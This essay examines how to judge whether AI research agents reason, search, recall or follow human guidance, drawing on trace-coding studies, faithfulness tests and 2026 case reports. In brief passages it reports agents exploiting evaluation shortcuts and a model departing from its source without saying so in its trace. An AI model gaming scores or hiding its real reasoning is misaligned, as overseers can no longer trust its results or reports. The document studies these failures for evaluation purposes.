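Finding out whether evidence changes an agent's plan requires reading the trace and classifying its steps. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues did this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a study of more than 25,000 runs in eight domains, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions in a solution. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each with two scaffolds (the software that prompts the model and passes on its tool calls).

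For a balanced sample of traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and gave a supporting quotation. In a second pass, it linked the steps into a graph, for example by connecting a result to the hypothesis it contradicted. The team then searched the graphs for patterns such as untested claims, where a hypothesis has no test attached, and ignored evidence, where no later step uses a result.

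| Pattern in the trace | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| A result ignored | 68% |
| A hypothesis left untested | 53% |
| A belief revised after refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

The model that coded the traces was also one of the models under test, but this seems a minor problem. On 25 traces, its codes matched the human coders' codes 95.7% of the time, while the human coders agreed with each other 92.6% of the time.

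A bigger concern is that the percentages are shares of traces. The 68% is the share in which the agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence it ignored. If an agent gathered 22 results per run and had a 5% chance of overlooking each one, about 68% of its traces would contain an ignored result. The 26% is a share of all the coded traces, including any in which the first hypothesis was right and needed no revision.

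Ignored evidence was most common (82%) in routine workflow tasks, where the agents did best, and least common (60%) in tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses. Some of the ignored results in workflow tasks may have needed no comment. The untested claims are harder to excuse, since they appeared in 63% of traces from the hypothesis-driven tasks. The three models are well behind current ones, so these rates may not hold for newer agents, but the method of coding traces would still work for those agents.

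Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated how much of the agents' performance came from the model and how much from the scaffold. They first gave each model separate questions that tested knowledge and reasoning in each domain, and estimated its ability with a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

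A second statistical model then predicted success on the actual tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance this model explained, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The 41.4% covers only reasoning ability as the questions measured it, although the paper's abstract attributes it to the base model as a whole. The two scaffolds differed mainly in how the agent wrote its tool calls, so a scaffold that generates and selects thousands of candidates could matter far more.

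The team then started agents partway through an earlier successful run. In the workflow tasks, one or two steps from that run were enough to improve success. When the task was to identify molecules or ions, or to plan a chemical synthesis, agents improved only if they received nearly the whole run, so they evidently couldn't do much with a good start. The logs in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) show a related weakness in machine learning research. Experts found the agents' first hypotheses cogent and interesting, but when experiments refuted them, the agents made small changes instead of rethinking the approach.

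### How widely research agents explore

An agent that carries ideas between fields should sometimes end up far from where it started. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured this distance for 219,655 research ideas. They combined five ways of prompting or organising agents with five language models, and gave each agent five related papers as a starting point. The prompts asked for novelty, in one case for ideas "unlike anything seen before". All but the simplest agents could search for more papers.

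Tang and Yang converted each idea and each human paper into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured the distance between two texts as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so the distance is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in one research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
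| Average distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were closer to the starting papers in all 12 fields, and closer to each other in all but mathematics. Tang and Yang conclude that current agents are better suited to "local elaboration" than to broadening research.

The agent's organisation considerably affected how far its ideas were from the starting papers. The average distance was 0.265 with a single prompt and 0.382 with Agent Laboratory, in which several agents discuss a proposal. Part of the remaining gap between the agents' ideas and the human papers may come from the comparison itself. Each human paper cited at least one of the starting papers, but the researchers had also read many others and had years of separate experience, while the agents all began with the same five papers. Four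 of the five models were also fairly small open ones.

Embeddings are also a crude way to look for analogical transfer. A paper that solves a known problem in protein folding with a method from economics would still be mostly about protein folding, so its embedding might be close to those of its starting papers. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) takes a more direct approach by measuring how far the algorithm in each agent-designed method is from the nearest known human one.

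An agent that explores narrowly may still be searching rather than reasoning its way to an answer. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that coding agents began with varied ideas but narrowed their strategy as a run went on. Once they found something that worked, they fell back on trying every setting and combining several models.

Li and colleagues found a similar preference for known methods in the finished solutions. They took the best of three solutions for each model and task, 252 in all, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them into eight categories using the code changes, version history and journal. The largest group, 111 solutions, layered several established techniques on a standard approach. Sixteen exploited a shortcut in the evaluation. Only three offered a novel approach, and even these used familiar components. One, by Kimi K2.7 Code, predicted the next frame of a video by estimating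 how the parts of the picture were moving.

The count of three is probably somewhat low. People checked every solution that Claude had labelled novel, but this would miss any novel solution that Claude had put in another category. Keeping only the best-scoring of three attempts would also have removed any original attempt that worked less well than a standard one. The tasks rewarded better scores, so the agents had little reason to try something new when a known method would work. The result is good evidence that agents on such tasks mostly adapt existing methods, but weaker evidence about what they can do when those methods fail.

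### Why a trace is weak evidence by itself

All the studies that code traces assume that the text is related to how the model got its answer. But a model can do part of the work without writing it down. An agent that remembered the antenna layout 0, 1, 4 and 6 could write out the counting argument and then give the remembered answer, and its trace would look like directed reasoning.

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. They can test this by editing the trace. In the antenna case, the evaluator could change "six possible distances" to "seven" and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on that step, or it may have corrected the error.

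*Position* (2026) describes another method, which is to change the problem in a way that should matter if the model's stated reason is the real one. Suppose the model writes that both ends of the track need an antenna because every distance from 1 to 6 must occur. If the track is seven kilometres long instead, one distance can go unused, so an end can stay empty. A model that still writes that both ends need an antenna probably wasn't using the reason it gave.

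In a third method, the evaluator uses unlearning to remove the knowledge behind one written step and checks whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that faithfulness results from this test and the editing test are related but asymmetric, so a good result on one can't replace the other. It also notes that researchers can check the tests themselves only on tasks where they have some independent idea of the true reasoning.

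*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically in its safety framework reports. Outside researchers have tested 18 frontier models, which shows that a common test is practical. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, whatever further training they have had. If this holds for the largest models, their traces should be more informative than those of small ones.

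*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports on three older models that were supposed to stick to a source text. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 81.3% of its traces classed as faithful. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's traces, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without saying so, in a trace that discussed only the document's structure. The same kind of wrong answer could therefore come with or without a stated reason, and an evaluator reading those GPT-4o traces would have missed the decision to depart from the source.

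The word "trace" may also refer to several kinds of text. A raw trace is what the model wrote while it worked. A summary is a shorter version, often written by another model, and it can leave out the dead ends that an evaluator needs to count. A narration is written after the result, when the writer knows which idea succeeded and can make the work look more direct than it was. Before drawing conclusions from a published trace, such as the one for the unit distance proof, an evaluator has to find out which kind it is.

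Outsiders usually can't see a closed model's raw trace. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) got several such models to write out intermediate reasoning, which it acknowledges might be rationalisation after the fact. It found that GPT-6 Astra settled on a correct line of reasoning earlier than other models, worked out elementary steps internally, and wrote down only the crucial ones. The paper describes this as directed reasoning. But the more a model works out internally, the less a short trace shows about how many alternatives it considered.

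An agent's description of its own ideas is even less reliable. *Automating ML for Science* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeatedly treated the cosine learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough. The schedule is a long-established way of adjusting how fast a model learns during training.

### The Station's published dialogues

The Station is a simulated research community whose developers publish the agents' full dialogues. The agents choose their own directions, run experiments, send each other mail and publish papers in a shared archive. *The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) reports that agents borrowed the idea of allowing for the density of data points from clustering, which sorts data into groups, and used it to combine measurements from single cells. A reader can check this claim in the dialogues by looking for the first mention of clustering and what prompted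 it.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave the Station questions from three recent machine learning papers but withheld the papers' findings. Six agents, running on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, worked for 300 rounds with no web access or human intervention. On average, they recovered 62.7% of the findings, while two other research systems recovered between 14% and 21%.

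One of the three papers examined whether a program that learned to push boxes around a puzzle makes internal plans. The dialogues show how one Station agent found a useful approach. It was studying how the program keeps track of walls and corridors, which has little to do with planning, when the Station interrupted it with a "Meta Reflection", a prompt that asks an agent to judge its work as a human researcher would. The agent recognised the problem and applied the same analysis to the boxes. People had written the pool of reflection prompts in advance, so they deserve some of the credit for the change. GPT-5.5 also wrote all the reflections, whichever model the agent normally used. A final report that discussed only the boxes would leave out this history.

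Du and Chung then removed both the reflections and the Supervisor, an agent that holds the others to their research proposals. Recovery on the box-pushing question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. A model's scaffold can evidently matter much more than the 1.5% that Ríos-García and colleagues attributed to theirs. The comparison with the other two systems is less clear, because Du and Chung matched experiment time but not token count.

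The dialogues can't rule out recall. The box-pushing paper appeared in 2025, so the models may have seen it in training, and Chung co-wrote it. However, the other systems, which used some of the same models, recovered only 6% to 19% of its findings, so the models couldn't simply recite them. Better evidence comes from a separate task on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait, such as a liking for cats, to another through unrelated training data, such as lists of numbers. The agents found that the trait passed on best when the trainable add-on to the second model had an intermediate capacity. Other researchers reported the same pattern in a paper released after the agents' knowledge cut-offs.

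Even this record has gaps. When a dialogue approaches about 300,000 tokens, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. Agents also describe their experiments to a coding assistant, which writes and runs the code and sends back a report. An evaluator would need the assistant's log to count failed programs. At the end of each run, a separate agent narrates the work in an 8,000-word report, and these reports are what Du and Chung scored. An evaluator should therefore use the reports only to identify a finding, then read the dialogues to learn how the agents reached it.

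### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. Their research could help show whether the model was using an idea before it mentioned it, which text can't establish.

For the depot problem, an evaluator could train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations to distinguish passages that use colouring arguments from similar passages that don't. The evaluator would then apply the probe to each token as the agent works. If the probe's output rises while the agent is still reading the map, long before the agent writes anything about dominoes or colours, this would suggest that the agent retrieved the source early and that the attempts in between contributed little. If the output rises only after hundreds of failed assignments, search is more likely to have led the agent to the idea.

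The probe could also be responding to something superficial, such as a map that sorts places into two kinds, so the evaluator should test it on map problems where colouring doesn't help. The idea may also be active without affecting the answer. To find out, the evaluator should suppress the activity and see whether the agent succeeds less often. Suppressing an unrelated idea to the same degree would show whether any interference lowers the success rate as much.

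The original box-pushing study used both steps. It found representations of the program's future moves and then altered them, which changed what the program did. The second step seems harder, since the Station's agents recovered more of the probe findings than of the intervention findings.

A probe can detect only a source the evaluator already suspects. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text could remove this limit, because nobody has to choose the concept in advance. But a translation can be fluent and wrong. If a tool reported that an agent was thinking about dominoes while reading the depot map, the evaluator would still need to suppress that activity and test whether the agent could solve the problem without it.

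## Case reports of results from 2026

Outsiders usually can't repeat the original run behind the best-known AI results of 2026 because the company used a model it hadn't released, so they have to rely on what the company published. Five questions help in assessing that record: how many attempts and tokens the result took, what people supplied, which ideas already existed, whether anyone has reproduced the result, and what the company hasn't disclosed.

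### A counterexample from number theory

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A straight row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a finer grid that does slightly better, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

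Erdős's grid is spaced so finely that one unit spans several squares. *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* (Understanding AI) gives the example of a spacing of 1/5, where each point has 12 neighbours exactly one unit away because 25 equals both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². With a spacing of 1/√65, each point has 16, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

The number of neighbours depends on how numbers factor. If the point (a, b) stands for the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, some ordinary primes split into two factors: 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from the centre, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i. There are four ways to choose the factors, and quarter turns put each product in four positions, which makes 16 neighbours. With t primes of this kind, there are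 4 × 2^t neighbours. Each extra prime doubles the number of neighbours but also enlarges the circle they lie on, and because each new prime is larger than the last, the circle soon becomes too big for the grid.

The model kept the list of primes fixed and changed the number system. An algebraic number field extends the ordinary fractions with the roots of an equation, such as i, a root of x² + 1 = 0. The field's degree measures the size of this extension, and in a field of high degree one prime can break into many factors. The model used a sequence of fields of increasing degree in which each of the t chosen primes breaks into f pairs of factors, and f grows without limit along the sequence. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^(tf) combinations.

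Some of these combinations are useless because they don't correspond to a number in the field. Removing them reduces the count by at most a factor of h, the field's class number. In the model's fields, h is no larger than H^f for some constant H, so at least (2^t / H)^f combinations remain. With invented values of t = 10 and H = 200, each increase of f by one multiplies this minimum by about five. Each remaining combination gives a step of length 1 from a point to a possible neighbour.

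These steps belong to a grid with f complex coordinates instead of one. The model took the grid points inside a bounded region and kept only their first coordinate, which is a point in the plane. No two grid points have the same first coordinate. Each step has length 1 in every coordinate, so neighbours are still exactly one unit apart in the plane. The number of points n is at most e^(Bf) for some constant B, and the average number of neighbours is at least e^(cf) for some c above zero. Each point therefore has at least n^(c/B) neighbours on average, a fixed power of n that Erdős's grid doesn't achieve.

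The new arrangements have more unit distances than grids of Erdős's kind only when the number of points is enormous. In a simplified version of the proof, Alon and colleagues calculate an exponent that exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10^−38. Sawin (2026) raised the exponent to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*. Understanding AI shows a small arrangement of a similar type with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances, while a grid of Erdős's kind with only 1,296 points has 7,632.

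Most of the parts already existed. Number theorists had built such towers of fields and used them to design codes and pack spheres in many dimensions. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument to study class groups. Codes and sphere packings are high-dimensional problems, so fields of high degree suit them. The new step was to use fields of growing degree for a problem in the plane.

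### The prompt, the trace and the cost

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* includes the full AI-written prompt. The prompt states the problem, defines what would count as a proof or a disproof, and excludes partial progress. It contains no hint of number theory. Its equal treatment of proof and disproof may have helped a little, since most mathematicians believed the conjecture. An AI grading system rated the solution as very likely correct before any person examined it. If this account is complete, nobody guided the model during the run. People chose the collection of Erdős problems that included this one and edited the proof afterwards.

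OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* is more than a hundred pages long. Because it is a rewritten summary, it can't provide a reliable count of failed ideas, but it does give the model's reasons for dropping many of them. These examples come from the first few pages:

| Idea | Why the model dropped it |
|---|---|
| Put many copies of a good arrangement side by side | The points increase but the neighbours per point don't |
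| Add up unit steps in many unrelated directions | It gives only about n log n pairs, fewer than Erdős's grid |
| Use the corners of a regular polygon as steps | The number of points grows too fast for the number of steps |
| Use powers of the number (3 + 4i)/5 as steps | It turns out to be Erdős's grid again |
| Copy dense arrangements from finite number systems | They may not exist in the real plane |

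The model turned to number fields about six pages in. It had noted that the best arrangements could always have algebraic coordinates, though perhaps of very high degree, and then raised the possibility that the high degree might be a source of counterexamples.

An early failure helps explain the final construction. The model had looked for algebraic integers (the whole numbers of a field) that have length 1 in every coordinate. Each field has only finitely many of these, too few to be useful. The final construction avoids this problem by using fractions with a fixed denominator.

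The model also changed its towers of fields late in the work. It had been using fields whose degrees grow by factors of two, but these required awkward conventions, and it wrote that an odd prime would avoid most of them. The final answer uses factors of three. These changes are good evidence of directed reasoning, provided the summary accurately reflects the information the model had at each point.

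Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who commented on the proof in the paper by Alon and colleagues, writes that the trace shows the model first going quickly through a vast number of ideas from many parts of mathematics, most of them aimed at a counterexample. After it reached the crucial idea, it "honed in on the proof quite methodically". Shankar concludes that current models can have original and ingenious ideas.

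Thomas Bloom gives more credit to patience and wide knowledge. He argues that a person would have needed to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove it, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough about towers of fields to finish. Few people would meet all four conditions, but the model did. Bloom's explanation fits Shankar's first phase well, since trying a vast array of ideas takes patience and knowledge.

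Will Sawin's explanation of why people missed the construction helps show what kind of search could have found it. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one field and let the circle grow. Sawin calculates that this gives essentially the same growth rate in every field, so a mathematician who tried several would see no reason to try a sequence of larger ones. A program like FunSearch, which follows improvements in a score, would have had the same difficulty. It couldn't have scored the finished construction by counting pairs either, because the advantage appears only in sets far too large for any computer to list. The model must have found it by mathematical argument, even if it tried many arguments first.

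Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from a changing family of fields of limited degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but he found this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails and involves many choices about the primes and the region. So at least one expert had thought of a central part of the idea and judged it too risky to pursue. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, but that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

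In *On LLM Math Capabilities*, Rybin (2026) estimates that the successful run cost less than $100. The estimate assumes the original trace was 20 times as long as the published summary, or at most two million tokens, priced at $50 per million. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the estimate leaves out any failed runs.

After checking the first proof, OpenAI (2026) reran its models on the problem with different token budgets. According to Understanding AI, the internal model succeeded about half the time with the largest budget. At that budget, selection between attempts could therefore have contributed only about one bit, so the proof wasn't a one-in-a-thousand accident.

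Rybin also takes an OpenAI curve that plots success against reasoning length, compares it with the curve expected from repeated independent attempts, and finds that longer reasoning helps more than repeated attempts would. Like the long proof attempts that Moalla and colleagues tested, this suggests that early work in a run helps later on, but it doesn't rule out a search that learns from its failures.

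Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5 could also refute the conjecture when given a small hint. To find out how much the hint contributed, someone would need to measure how often GPT-5.5 succeeds without it.

### Navier–Stokes with 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for determining whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where the speed becomes infinite within a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

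The agents used about 130 billion tokens on the problem, at least 65,000 times Rybin's estimate for the unit distance proof. They also sent each other 2.7 million messages. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff organised the work:

1. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, they set agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems.
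2. They gave separate groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, versions A and B called for a proof that flows stay smooth, and versions C and D for a disproof.
3. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours. They found a singularity in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), without any outside force.
4. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts.
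5. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model during the work.
6. A group of roughly 10,000 agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

The number of agents is a poor measure of the number of attempts, because the agents exchanged messages and the pooling step selected promising partial results and fed them back, much as an evolutionary system does. A very large search was enough, but nobody has reported what a smaller group could do with the same Euler solution and pooled insights, so it is unclear whether a search that large was necessary.

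Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, estimated the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that company representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. Willison (2026) reaches the same figure by pricing the 300 billion tokens the agents used on all the problems at GPT-6 Astra's public rates. At those rates, the 130 billion tokens used for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

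The outside force is central to the proof. For a fluid of constant density, the force per unit of mass is

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

where u is the velocity, p is the pressure divided by the density, and ν is the viscosity. It is easy to write down a flow that develops a singularity and then use this formula to calculate a force that would produce it. Normally that force becomes infinite as well. The difficulty is to design a flow in which the terms on the right grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

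Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed much of the strategy. Their method combines an infinite cascade of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, into a flow with a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force was rough. According to Quanta Magazine, the remaining problem was to make the force smooth. The European Mathematical Society (2026) describes OpenAI's solution as closely related to a strategy by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites.

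The agents may have found these papers in the stored copy of the internet they could read, or they may have already known the method from training. OpenAI hasn't released the agents' messages, so outsiders can't tell whether an agent worked out how to make the force smooth or found a way after thousands of failed cascades.

### The dispute over where the idea came from

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method with help from several companies' models. On 15 August they found a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth force, and a week later they had checked the proof in Lean. They announced the result about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says that they had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and that he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on these sessions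 but got no answer.

In a public statement reported by Live Science, Buckmaster said the word "forced" was a "bright red flag" because almost nobody else was working on that approach. However, versions C and D of the official problem allow an outside force, and OpenAI gave its agents all four versions. OpenAI could therefore have chosen the forced problem without a leak.

The similarity of method is harder to interpret. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said the model had solved the Euler problem by a totally different method from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar one. OpenAI maintains that the proofs differ significantly. The proofs could be similar in method and still differ significantly if the pair and the agents started from the same published work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

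OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. In its announcement, it acknowledged that de-identified data from their use of its products might have helped improve its models. According to KDnuggets in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026), OpenAI has since said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. That statement covers the period of the August breakthrough but not the earlier drafts, since the project had been under way for most of a year.

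Even if no mathematics leaked, the rumour was useful, because a problem that somebody has apparently just solved is much more worth spending millions of dollars on than one that may be out of reach. Terence Tao warned that researchers may stop sharing promising directions if a rumour can set off such an effort. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the related question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

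The two sides also disagree about how much people contributed to OpenAI's proof. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* quotes a message in which Bubeck told Alpöge that the model had worked "with very little human input". Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue. Bubeck replies that his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not meaningfully contribute to the mathematics. The steps OpenAI published fit parts of both accounts, because staff did a great deal to direct the agents but may not have supplied any fluid dynamics.

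Buckmaster and Bubeck also disagree about authorship. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice wanted Alpöge removed as an author and asked why Buckmaster would ruin his career by going public. According to TNW, Bubeck denies trying to remove Alpöge from Buckmaster and Alpöge's own work. He says he was discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof and thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of the rewrite. He has apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler result and says it offered them a joint announcement.

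The agents' logs would be the best evidence of how they found the method, because the logs would show what an agent had read before it first mentioned a layered cascade. They wouldn't show what the model had learned in training, so OpenAI would also need to run a version of the model trained without any of the pair's sessions.

### Hundreds of results and the missing failures

In August OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of Astra, the model it was then preparing for release. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote each proof in Lean. For each result, OpenAI also published the model's narration of its thinking, which is weaker evidence than a raw trace.

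The August results make lucky search less convincing as a general explanation of AI mathematics. Gowers was relieved to learn that the model's unit distance result was a counterexample and not a proof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Some of the August results are also constructions or counterexamples, but others are general theorems, such as one that gives the largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centre of mass is its only interior point with whole-number coordinates. A single lucky example can't prove a statement about all such bodies, although a model could still try many proofs before finding one that works.

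The $2,000 figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model failed to solve. In October OpenAI released a larger set of 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%. This is much more informative than a list of successes, but OpenAI released prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check whether the other prompts included hints.

Anthropic's Claude Fable reportedly reproduced about half of the August set. This makes it less likely that those results depended on a secret prompt or a very lucky run at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about recall, because the answers were public by then. Even a model that hasn't seen a proof benefits from knowing whether to prove a conjecture or look for a counterexample.

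In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Daniel Litt notes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from trying entire lists of problems and solving some of them. Human mathematicians usually choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply. Wood adds that the unit distance result doesn't show all the times an AI has claimed to have a proof and been wrong. OpenAI says it tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but doesn't say how many problems it included or how many proofs failed.

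Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves about 0.4% of minor open problems on one attempt. This could mean that it reliably solves a few problems and none of the others, or that it has a small chance on every problem. More attempts would help only in the second case.

Rybin thinks the first description is mostly right but wants more experiments. Adamczewski and Bloom's repeated runs of GPT-6 Astra also support that description. The success rate of about half on the unit distance problem makes it seem more likely that the model can solve the problem than that it made a lucky guess after many attempts.

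Failed attempts by other companies can also go unreported. If ten companies try the same famous problem and only one succeeds, the public may hear only about that one. Even a company that reports every token its own agents used may not know how many its competitors used on failed runs.

### Elliptic curves and an enzyme system

Some results are much easier to classify. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so the central idea came from a person and the new curves came from search. AI may have helped narrow that search, but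 the higher ranks alone don't show how much. They also don't settle whether ranks have a limit.

Search contributed just as clearly to a biological result, though it is less clear what people contributed. In September Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October.

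Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it didn't train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team couldn't access them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

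Seeing the prompts would be especially useful here. People supplied much of the discovery if they told the agents which enzyme family to examine, even if the agents did all the searching. But if they asked only for unusual systems in the databases, the agents had to narrow the possibilities themselves.

### What the records rule out

Of these cases, the unit distance record rules out the most alternative explanations. Nobody knew of a counterexample, so the model couldn't have recalled the complete answer, and the published prompt contains no guidance towards it. The construction is also too large for a program to have found it by trying arrangements of points and counting the unit-distance pairs. It remains unclear how many ideas the model searched through, and whether it remembered the use of similar towers in coding theory or independently thought of applying them to the plane.

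For Navier–Stokes, the record rules out that the agents received only the problem statement and worked without direction. It doesn't show whether they made the force smooth by reasoning or by large-scale trial and error. The accounts conflict, so the pair's earlier drafts might also have helped, but the published work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could explain the similarity without them.

The low cost of the August results is evidence that the successful runs didn't rely on an enormous search. It doesn't rule out that the agent recalled important steps, that the prompts contained hints, or that many attempts on other problems failed. The October figures include the unsolved problems, but there are too few prompts to show much about human guidance.

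| Result | Attempts and cost | What people supplied | Existing ideas | Reproduction | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | Perhaps 2 million tokens; about half of reruns succeed at the largest budget | Choice of problems, later editing | Towers of fields, class-group argument | OpenAI's reruns; GPT-5.5 with a hint | Raw trace, number of other problems |
| Ten results, August | About $200 each | Choice of problems, help with manuscripts | Differ by problem | About half, by Claude Fable | Raw traces, number of failures |
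| Navier–Stokes, September | About 10,000 agents, 130 billion tokens | Problem versions, Euler solution in prompts, pooling | Forcing with layered cascades | Proof checked in Lean, no reported rerun | Agents' messages, details of training data |
| 372 results, October | About 4,000 problems | Unclear for most results | Differ by problem | Difficult without the prompts | All but ten prompts |

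## Why the difference matters for threat models

A threat model describes who could cause harm, how, and with what resources. The evidence for one is often a demonstration, such as an agent breaking into a simulated network. What the demonstration implies about other people and targets depends on how the agent succeeded.

Suppose an agent finds a serious flaw in a widely used program. Each explanation leads to a different threat model:

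| How the agent found the flaw | What a second success would take | Who and what to worry about |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Another large budget and a fast automatic check | Well-funded actors, and targets they can test cheaply |
| Directed reasoning | Access to the model | Poorer actors too, and fields where each trial is slow |
| Recall | Another target with the same known weakness | Anyone with the model, but only methods somebody has already described |
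| Human guidance | A person with similar expertise | Experts, who can now work faster |

The best defence also depends on how the agent found the weakness. If it recalled a published weakness, fixing published weaknesses removes much of the danger. If it searched, the company that runs the model could watch for accounts making thousands of similar attempts, but this wouldn't catch an agent that needs only three attempts.

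### The cost of one success

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, one success takes 1/p attempts on average. Its expected cost is therefore

(cost to propose + cost to check) / p

*When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, argues that a low success rate can make a task look out of reach even when an attacker could afford enough attempts to succeed. This matters most when attackers can choose among many targets and retry without consequence. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes.

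Take a harmless engineering problem, the design of a quieter ventilation fan. An agent proposes blade shapes at $10 each, and one in 1,000 is quiet enough. A more capable agent gets it right one time in five. Checking might be free, if a simulation on the firm's own computer settles the matter, or it might cost $5,000 for a prototype and a sound test:

| | p = 1/1,000 | p = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free checking | $10,000 | $50 |
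| $5,000 per check | $5,010,000 | $25,050 |

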